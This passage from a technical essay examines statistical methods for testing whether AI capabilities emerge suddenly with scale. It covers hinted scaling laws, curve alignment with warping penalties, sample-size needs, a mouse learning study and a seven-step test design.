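The rescaled loss curves are identical, but the skill appears at three different points in normalised time because it depends on absolute loss, and the rescaling removes differences in absolute loss.

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, have since extended the collapse to some task scores. They convert accuracy to log odds, the logarithm of its distance above a floor divided by its distance below 100%. They also fit two offsets, one for the start of the curve and one for the score. With these changes, the curves for HellaSwag and several other tests collapsed across model sizes. None of the tests they name is among the four on which Du and colleagues found a threshold, so it is still unclear whether the collapse extends to skills that appear late.

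The method now works for loss at very large scale. Bu and colleagues used much smaller models and the first three of 95 checkpoints from a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters to forecast that model's loss curve. The forecast was within 0.68% of the actual loss at all the remaining checkpoints.

### Hints that make a test easier

Loss and normalised time both change the horizontal axis. Researchers can also change the difficulty of the test and see how far the capability curve moves. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, do this by giving models partial help. At hint level $H=0$ the test is unchanged, and higher levels provide more help. They used three kinds of hint:

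- Truncation shows the model the first part of a correct solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden.
- Logit mixing adds the preferences of a stronger "teacher" model to the tested model's own preferences at every token. The teacher sees the full solution.

The most detailed results come from Delphi, a family of models built for scaling experiments, with twelve training budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations and three seeds at every budget except the largest. On GSM8K without hints, no model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored above 2%. When masking hid half of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Stronger hints moved the accuracy curves to the left, towards smaller models, and the curves for different hint levels rarely crossed.

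van Adrichem and colleagues describe all the curves of a family with one formula, which they call the floored sigmoid law. With $C$ as the base-10 logarithm of compute or parameters, the predicted accuracy is

$$
\max\!\big(F,\; B+(A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1C+\beta_2H+\beta_3)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .
$$

$F$ is the floor at which small models stay, $A$ is the ceiling, and $B$ is the lower end of the S-shaped curve. The three $\beta$s set the curve's steepness and position. The law has six fitted numbers per family and kind of hint, while fitting a separate curve to every model and every hint level takes between 42 and 102 numbers.

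| Kind of hint | Average error of the joint law (percentage points) | Average error of separate curves (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Truncation | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Logit mixing (Delphi only) | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The joint law fits nearly as well with far fewer fitted parameters, which is evidence that the curves share a shape. Forecasts are a stricter test. Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing, fitted only to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, to predict the unhinted GSM8K accuracy of the 10²³-operation model. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and the prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² operations.

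Forecasts from partial solutions alone were less accurate, because weak models can't make much use of a partial solution. Even when truncation showed the whole solution, no Delphi model below 10²² operations scored above 12%. The average of the masking and truncation forecasts did better, beating the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons across five model families and three tests. In one comparison, the ordinary curve predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

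The number of seeds also affected the logit-mixing forecasts for Delphi. Their average error was 3.3 points with all the seeds and 10.2 points with only the original seed at each budget.

Forecasting through loss was less successful. Van Adrichem and colleagues first predicted the loss on correct solutions from compute, and then predicted accuracy from that loss. When fitted only to small models, this forecast stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Adding eleven stronger models from outside the family fixed the second step, but small errors in the predicted loss then caused large errors in the predicted accuracy, because the target model was close to the steepest part of the curve. Krajewski and colleagues also found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than using an intermediate measure.

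A hint must also reveal something that the unhinted score doesn't. Suppose a hint gives the model the right answer with probability $H$. A model with unhinted accuracy $a$ then scores $H+(1-H)a$. All models that score zero without hints have the same score at every hint level, so the hints can't show which of them is closer to learning the task. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that no forecast can benefit from such hints, because they are equivalent to applying a new scoring rule to the old scores.

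Earlier experiments also moved the onset. Snell and colleagues did this with fine-tuning in 2024. Andy Jones (2021), as van Adrichem and colleagues recount, varied the board size in a board game. On larger boards, the curves of playing strength against compute kept the same S shape and only moved along the compute axis.

### What parallel contours leave open

A contour joins all the combinations of compute and hint level that give the same accuracy. For masking and truncation, van Adrichem and colleagues found roughly parallel diagonal contours, and for logit mixing nearly straight ones. The floored sigmoid law has exactly parallel contours above its floor, because

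$$
\beta_1C+\beta_2H=\beta_1\!\left(C+\frac{\beta_2}{\beta_1}H\right).
$$

Raising the hint level by 0.1 therefore shifts the accuracy curve $0.1\,\beta_2/\beta_1$ units to the left. If $\beta_2/\beta_1=2$, the shift is 0.2 units on the logarithmic axis, equivalent to using about 1.6 times the compute, whether the model's accuracy is 10% or 90%. Parallel contours are thus evidence that hints change when accuracy rises, but not the shape of the curve.

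The direction of the contours doesn't show how steep the S-shaped rise is, because the direction depends only on the ratio of $\beta_2$ to $\beta_1$, while the steepness depends on $\beta_1$ itself. The middle 80% of the rise takes up $2\ln 9/\beta_1\approx4.4/\beta_1$ units of the axis. With $\beta_1=2$ and $\beta_2=4$, that is 2.2 units, or about 160 times the compute. With $\beta_1=10$ and $\beta_2=20$, it is 0.44 units, or less than three times the compute. The contours run in the same direction in both cases but are a fifth as far apart in the second, so finding the transition width requires measuring their spacing.

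For the original test, that measurement still depends heavily on assuming that all hint levels share one steepness. Delphi's unhinted accuracy stays near zero until 10²² operations and reaches only 25.9% at 10²³, so the successful forecast supports the law only for the beginning of the unhinted rise. Because the law is continuous, it could also miss a jump between two training budgets.

For masking on Delphi, the contours flattened among the smaller models instead of staying parallel. Logit mixing failed more clearly on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, where smaller models outscored larger ones at some hint levels. The smaller models had weaker preferences between tokens, so the teacher influenced their answers more. Rescaling the teacher's preferences largely restored the expected order, but van Adrichem and colleagues chose this correction after seeing the problem.

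### Shift-only alignment

The simplest limited warp avoids pinching because it only slides one curve sideways, to the position where the squared vertical gap between the two curves is smallest.

Sliding the later ramp 0.4 units to the left makes the curves in the delay pair identical, reducing the square root of the squared gap from 0.61 to 0. In the sharpening pair, the midpoints already match and no slide improves the fit. The remaining gap can be calculated from two triangles.

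Let the gradual ramp have width $W$ and the steep one width $w$. When the steep ramp begins, the gradual one has already reached a height of $(W-w)/(2W)$. The gap grows in a straight line to that height and then shrinks to zero at the midpoint, which makes a triangle with a base of $W/2$. The second half of the climb has the same triangle upside down. The integral of a squared triangle is a third of its base times its squared height, so the two together give

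$$
2\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac W2\cdot\left(\frac{W-w}{2W}\right)^2=\frac{(W-w)^2}{12\,W}.
$$

With $W=0.5$ and $w=0.1$, this is 0.027, and its square root is about 0.16. Shift-only alignment therefore separates the two pairs, which full elastic alignment could not do.

The result also holds up fairly well with few models. With the ten evenly spaced models from the slope-alignment example, the residual is 0.16 if the steep climb falls between two models and 0.12 if its midpoint falls exactly on the fifth model. The same change in position reduced the distance between aligned slopes much more, from 1.6 to 0.3. Noise is also a smaller problem because this method doesn't require estimating slopes. With 100 independent questions per model, chance errors alone would produce a residual of about 0.03.

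However, a residual of this size can have other causes, such as a lower ceiling. If two families improve over the same narrow stretch in the middle of the axis but one levels off at 1 and the other at 0.8, the residual is about 0.14. An analyst therefore has to look at where the curves differ. A difference in steepness produces gaps of opposite sign on either side of the midpoint, while a lower ceiling produces a gap that continues to the end.

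Allowing an even stretch as well as a slide would remove the residual from both pairs, but the fitted values would still distinguish them. The delay pair needs a slide of 0.4 and no stretch, while the sharpening pair needs a fivefold stretch around its midpoint. Any remaining gap would be a difference in the shape of the rise or in its starting and final scores.

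## What a usable test would need

As of December 2026, no published study of scaling curves uses elastic alignment, so anyone testing a claim of sudden emergence this way must build the test from methods that statisticians developed for other curves, such as walking forces, emotional ratings and learning in mice. The main obstacles are noise, which alignment can turn into an apparent timing difference, and a shortage of data, since most capability curves have too few points to show how steep they are.

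### Noise that looks like a delay

Suppose two families have 11 models each, evenly spaced along an axis from 0 to 1. Every model has a true accuracy of 5% on a test of 200 questions, so it gets 10 right on average, and its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. By luck, the model at 0.3 in one family and the model at 0.7 in the other each get 14 right. All the others get 10.

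Each curve then has one bump of two points. Free alignment matches the bumps perfectly, giving an amplitude distance of 0 and a phase distance of 27°. Neither family has learned anything, yet this phase distance is larger than the 25° for the delay pair, in which one curve did rise later.

This kind of over-alignment also happens with more complex curves. In *Data-Driven, Soft Alignment of Functional Data Using Shapes and Landmarks*, Guo, Wu and Srivastava (2022) aligned two noisy curves that each had one tall peak and many small ones. The program matched each curve's tall peak with a small peak in the other.

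In *Enhancing Empathic Accuracy* (Nghiem, Kouros and colleagues, 2024), viewers watched someone describe an emotional event and continuously rated how the speaker felt. The speakers had also rated their own feelings. In one example, free alignment matched a viewer's peak at about 40 seconds with a small peak, probably noise, in the speaker's ratings at about 65 seconds. For that match to be correct, the viewer would have had to foresee the emotion about 25 seconds before the speaker felt it.

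In simulations based on these ratings, where the true curves were known, free alignment could be worse than none. For one of the four videos, the average squared distance from the true curve was 11.8 after free alignment and 5.6 without any. Free alignment also overestimated the correlation between viewer and speaker by 0.14 on average, from a true value of about 0.65.

### What penalties restrict

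The usual remedy is to make warping costly. Instead of minimising only the squared distance between the SRVFs, the program minimises

$$
\|q_1-(q_2,\gamma)\|^2+\lambda\,R(\gamma),
$$

where $R$ measures how far the warp is from leaving the axis unchanged, or how rough it is. With $\lambda=0$ warping is free, and with a very large $\lambda$ there is none.

Borgert, Hannig and colleagues (2024), in *Elastic Shape Analysis of Movement Data*, show how much the alignment depends on $\lambda$. They aligned 2,686 curves of the force between foot and ground, recorded from 454 people with knee arthritis. Most steps produce two peaks of vertical force, but some produce almost a single peak. With no penalty, the warps looked like staircases, because the program drastically stretched and squeezed curves with different shapes. With $\lambda=4$, it hardly warped the curves at all. The researchers tried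 a range of values, inspected the results by eye and settled on 2. They call the choice of $\lambda$ an open area of research.

For capability curves, a staircase-shaped warp is an ambiguous warning, because it also appears when one model family improves in a straight line and another in a few steep steps. A penalty that smooths the warp moves some of the difference in steepness from phase to amplitude, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. Two analysts using different values of $\lambda$ could therefore disagree about how much of the difference was due to timing.

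Statisticians also disagree about whether penalizing warping helps. Borgert and colleagues report substantial benefits, while Guo and colleagues argue that a penalty only limits the amount of warping, regardless of the curves' shapes, and seldom prevents over-alignment. They prefer to add outside information through landmarks, which are points known to correspond between curves. Their method pulls these points together without forcing an exact match.

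The two-point bumps suggest when each view is right. With $R=\|\sqrt{\gamma'}-1\|^2$, a common choice, and scores in percentage points, leaving the bumps unmatched adds 8 to the alignment objective, the sum of all their rises and falls. Matching them adds $0.21\lambda$, which is smaller only if $\lambda$ is below about 37. For a delay pair that rises by 80 points, leaving the rises unmatched adds 160 and matching them adds $0.19\lambda$, which is smaller up to a $\lambda$ of about 840. A setting of 200 would block the false match and allow the real one. But it would also block a real rise of a few points, because the penalty does not separate a small signal from noise of the same size. The right setting also depends on units. Switching from percentages to fractions shrinks all these values of $\lambda$ a hundredfold.

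Wu (2026), in *Sobolev-Regularized Objective Functions for Robust Pairwise Alignment of Functional Data*, compares the older penalties and finds a weakness in each. Penalties on how far points move discourage large but real shifts. The penalty on $\sqrt{\gamma'}$ is hard on smooth, even stretching. Penalising the warp's second derivative doesn't guarantee that the warp never runs backwards. Wu's alternative works on the logarithm of the warp's slope, with its average subtracted:

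$$
\psi(t)=\ln\gamma'(t)-\int_0^1\ln\gamma'(s)\,ds, \qquad
R=\int_0^1\psi'(t)^2\,dt+\int_0^1\psi''(t)^2\,dt .
$$

This Sobolev penalty limits how quickly the log slope changes and how sharply it bends. It also limits the slope itself, so if $R=1$, the steepest part of the warp can be at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times as steep as the flattest. That prevents pinching, so the program can safely match the original heights instead of estimating slopes, which would amplify the noise.

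That is an advantage for noisy scores. However, the penalty is zero only when the warp leaves the axis unchanged, so it still favours small warps. With both ends of the axis fixed, even a pure delay needs a warp whose slope changes, so it is penalised. The theory also covers only pairs of curves so far.

Nghiem and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard cap on how far any point may move. Research on reaction times suggests that people lag by no more than about 11 seconds, so the team tried caps of 6, 8 and 10 seconds. In simulations with an 8-second cap, the results stayed accurate when the true limit was within about two seconds of the cap. A cap has a meaningful unit, but it doesn't stop alignment from removing differences in steepness. Aligning the sharpening pair requires no point to move by more than 0.2, while aligning the delay pair requires a shift of 0.4. A cap of 0.2 would therefore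 remove the entire fivefold difference in steepness but only half the delay.

For capability curves, then, the kind of movement matters more than the amount, because sliding a curve any distance preserves its steepness. Simulations by Nghiem and colleagues give some support for allowing only slides. For all four videos, the best fixed delay came closer to the true curves than free warping did, even though the simulated timing errors were not simple delays. Free warping did better in another simulation, in which viewers and speakers agreed closely.

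### How many models, questions and runs

If a model has true accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 200 questions, that is 1.5 percentage points at an accuracy of 5% and 3.5 at 50%. The error is smaller near the floor, but the improvements an analyst hopes to see there are also smaller.

Three of the datasets already discussed differ greatly in what they could show.

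| Data | Points per curve | Runs | Distance between neighbouring points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic | 4 sizes | 1 per size | 3.7 to 26 times the parameters |
| Delphi | 12 compute budgets | 3 per budget, except the largest | 2.6 times the compute, on average |
| PolyPythias | 154 checkpoints | 10 per model size | Mostly 1,000 steps, or 0.7% of the run |

An S-shaped curve has four unknowns: its floor, ceiling, midpoint and width. Four model sizes can determine these but leave no data to check whether the shape is right. Delphi has twelve compute budgets, but on GSM8K without hints, accuracy stays near zero up to 10²² operations, so most of the points lie on the floor. The PolyPythias checkpoints are dense enough to measure a rise within a training run, but this doesn't show how steeply an ability grows with model size.

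The important number is how many points fall inside the rise. Suppose accuracy follows a logistic curve from 0 to 100%, and $m$ models fall within its transition width, here the middle 80% of the rise. If each answers $n$ questions, the standard error of the estimated width, as a fraction of the width, is approximately

$$
\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{n\,m}} .
$$

With 200 questions and four models inside the rise, this is only 4%. Differences between runs can easily be larger. If the true width varies by 30% from run to run, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 9%. With a single run, the variation can't be estimated at all. Once a test has a few hundred questions, adding runs is therefore often more useful than adding questions. The exception is the flat start of the curve, where only a much larger test can detect slow progress.

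Some alignment methods are designed for sparse or noisy curves. *Bayesian Framework for Simultaneous Registration and Estimation* (2019) smooths and aligns the curves in one step, so the uncertainty from smoothing carries over into the warps. Bauer and colleagues note that Bayesian methods can describe the uncertainty in phase and amplitude together, but require a lot of computation. But no method can make up for missing models. If only four data points cover a score's rise, the result mostly reflects the analyst's assumptions.

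### Learning curves of mice

The closest precedent is a neuroscience study, *Functional Modeling of Learning and Memory Dynamics in Cognitive Disorders* (Battagliola, Benoit and colleagues, 2025). It compared 17 mice with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in short-term memory, and 16 that had sham surgery. Each mouse pressed one of two levers and then had to press the other to get a reward. Training lasted 19 days, with at least 2,022 trials per mouse. After training, the mice had to wait 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds between the two presses.

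The data record only whether each trial was right or wrong, and the alignment method uses these results without first turning them into daily percentages. It alternates between estimating each mouse's probability of success and finding the warp that makes the mouse's results most likely. Battagliola and colleagues kept the curves and warps smooth by building each from only four basic curves.

To compare the groups, they measured the squared gap between the group averages, then shuffled the group labels 1,000 times to see how often chance produced a gap as large. They did this for the original curves, the aligned curves and the warps.

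| Stage | p-value, original curves | p-value, aligned curves | p-value, warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | 0.056 | 0.350 | 0.019 |
| 2-second delay | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| 4-second delay | below 0.001 | 0.066 | 0.006 |
| 8-second delay | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.224 |
| 16-second delay | 0.112 | 0.362 | 0.198 |

Battagliola and colleagues conclude that the damage slowed learning but did not reduce the mice's eventual performance. Their separate tests make this a far better design than comparing two averages, but the evidence for the conclusion is modest. A p-value of 0.350 with 33 mice doesn't establish that the groups performed equally well, and the p-value of 0.019 is weaker evidence because it is one of fifteen results. The curves for learning the task also mostly rise, from about 50% to about 90%, so a warp can absorb a difference in steepness as well as a late start. The conclusion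 that speed mattered five times as much as performance during training is even weaker, because five was the largest weight they tried.

They acknowledge that the split between phase and amplitude may not be identifiable and suggest repeating the analysis with other alignment methods.

The design can also be used for training runs followed through checkpoints, with runs in place of mice and test questions in place of trials, but it needs enough runs. With three runs per family, the six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Swapping the groups leaves the size of the gap unchanged, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.1. Four runs per family lower the minimum to 0.03. Models also answer the same questions at every checkpoint, which makes errors at neighbouring checkpoints similar, so an analyst should resample the questions as well as the runs.

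### A test in seven steps

A test of whether one family improves more steeply than another could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the scale axis, its range and the measure of steepness before looking at the scores.
2. Train several seeds of each family, save closely spaced checkpoints, and keep one curve per run. For a question about model size, train several seeds at every size and treat each run as a separate observation.
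3. Score the same answers by exact match and by a continuous measure, and keep the result for every question.
4. Fit three nested models, which allow a shift, a shift and an even stretch, and a free warp.
5. Simulate data from the shift-only model to find out how much the stretch improves the fit by chance.
6. Report the transition width of every run, with its uncertainty.
7. Repeat the test on runs that played no part in any of these choices.

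*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) shows why researchers should choose the measure in advance. Wang reanalysed published training curves from four models to test whether models learn tasks in a consistent order, particularly when one task is a component of another. Ranking tasks by the area under each curve made the order of linked tasks slightly more consistent than that of unlinked ones. Ranking them by the steepest step reversed the difference. In the main analysis, neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, but a researcher free to choose the measure afterwards could have reported either.

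The moment when a curve crosses a threshold is also a poor measure of its steepness. Wang points out that a scaling law's exponent, coefficient and floor can each change that moment.

The shift model and the shift-and-stretch model can share one formula. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the midpoints of the two rises, then

$$
f_2(t)=f_1\!\left(m_1+\frac{t-m_2}{b}\right).
$$

Setting $b=1$ allows only a shift. If $b$ is free, it is the ratio of the two transition widths, so $b=5$ means the second family's rise takes up five times as much of the axis. The free warp replaces the expression in brackets with any $\gamma(t)$. It can match any two rising curves with the same floor and ceiling, so it is mainly useful for finding differences that timing can't explain, such as a dip or a lower ceiling.

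A model with a free $b$ can never fit worse than one with $b=1$, so the analyst needs to know how much improvement to expect by chance. The analyst fits the shift-only model to the real data and uses it to generate, say, 1,000 artificial datasets with the same checkpoints, number of questions and variation between runs. Fitting both models to each artificial dataset shows how much the fit improves by chance alone. If it improves at least as much as it did on the real data in only 10 of the 1,000 datasets, the p-value is 0.01. The analyst can measure fit by the gap that remains after shift-only alignment, although a likelihood based on the counts of right and wrong answers uses the data more efficiently.

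To estimate the uncertainty in the widths, the test should resample whole runs. Borgert and colleagues similarly resampled whole patients, including all of each patient's steps. Treating 154 checkpoints from one run as 154 independent observations would make the interval far too narrow.

Held-out runs guard against choices that happen to suit the first set. Wang also proposes forecasting results at larger budgets and comparing the errors with those of rival formulas. One rival formula gives both systems the same exponent but lets one use resources more efficiently, which for a power law is a pure shift.

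### Simpler rivals

If a curve rises only once, most of this test can be done by fitting an S-shaped curve to each run, without elastic alignment. The fitted midpoints and slopes give the shift and the stretch directly. The exact formula can be hard to choose. *EdgeBench* (2026), which models how AI systems' scores grow with time spent in an environment, found that several S-curves fitted almost equally well, and chose among them by their presumed mechanism.

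The choice of curve may hardly affect the transition width. A logistic curve can match the cumulative curve of a normal distribution to within one percentage point everywhere, and their widths then differ by less than 1%. Asymmetrical curves can give different widths, so an analyst should also try at least one of those.

A change-point test divides the axis into segments and checks whether separate levels or slopes fit better than a single one. It can detect a change in slope on a smooth S-curve, or several changes in level on a steady climb. A positive result is therefore evidence against a constant level or slope, but it doesn't establish a jump.

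Broken power laws join power laws with different exponents. With one break, the formula is

$$
y=a+b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f},
$$

where $d$ is the position of the break and $f$ controls how gradual it is. This gives a direct estimate of sharpness, but it has six unknowns and the curve is always continuous. A good fit can support a sharp bend, never a true discontinuity.

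Elastic alignment is more useful when curves have several features to match. Borgert and colleagues checked this by predicting the width of the gap in the knee joint, a sign of arthritis severity, from either three standard peak measurements or 16 measures from their analysis of whole aligned curves. The peaks explained 2.4% of the variation and the whole-curve measures explained 20%. Adding the whole-curve measures to the peaks improved the prediction (p = 0.016), but adding the peaks to the whole-curve measures didn't (p = 0.34). A capability curve with several stages might also justify the added complexity of elastic alignment.

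### A break seen in a few model sizes

These requirements would rule out a recent claim by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026). In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, they used language models to score 49 models' replies to simulated users seeking emotional support, whose messages were written by other language models. Before scoring, they predicted that larger models would be gradually better at matching their tone to the user's feelings. They rejected this prediction in all four model families they examined and concluded that "emergence-like jumps dominate".

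Part of their evidence is Cliff's delta, the chance that a random score from the larger model is higher than one from the smaller model, minus the reverse chance. In every model family, it exceeded their threshold of 0.5 between at least one pair of neighbouring sizes. But if scores are normally distributed and their mean rises by one standard deviation with each increase in size, delta is 0.52 every time. Steady improvement can therefore pass the threshold, so the result shows that some differences between sizes were large, but not that any were sudden.

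They also fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes to three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For most qualities, the lines explained 76% to 86% of the variation, which they took as a sign of jumps. But a smooth curve that makes 80% of its rise by 9 billion parameters and then levels off would also fall in that range, at 83%. A bug also left the models' private reasoning in 72%, 43% and 28% of replies, from the smallest model to the largest, which may have lowered the smaller models' scores and exaggerated the differences.

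Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a broken power law would be the proper model and that it needs at least five model sizes, and they plan to add two. They say strong emergence requires agreement between a broken power law, a change-point test and a test for bends, and their evidence here falls well short of that standard. Adding models wouldn't be enough for the other three families, because their developers identify sizes by names such as "mini" or "flash". Those names give the order of the sizes but not how far apart they are, so the steepness of those curves is undefined.

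### What each result would support

The table assumes that the analyst fixed the axis in advance and measured the variation between runs.

| Result | What it supports | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| A shift fits, and the interval for $b$ is narrow and includes 1 | One family improves earlier, with similar steepness on this axis | That both families learn the task in the same way |
| Adding a stretch improves the fit more than chance would, also in held-out runs | One family's rise is steeper on this axis | A jump, or greater steepness on every axis |
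| Only a free warp fits | The rises differ in shape, perhaps because they have different stages | A common underlying process |
| Even a free warp leaves more than noise | A dip, or a different total rise | A difference in timing alone |
| The rise is steep by exact match and gradual by a continuous score | The scoring rule contributes to the steepness | That success at the whole task will come gradually |
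| Each run rises steeply, but at widely different times | Chance affects when a run learns the skill | That learning is gradual, even if the average is |
| No run shows an intermediate score | An upper limit on the transition width | A true discontinuity |
| The interval for $b$ is very wide | That the data are too sparse to compare steepness | That the families are equally steep |
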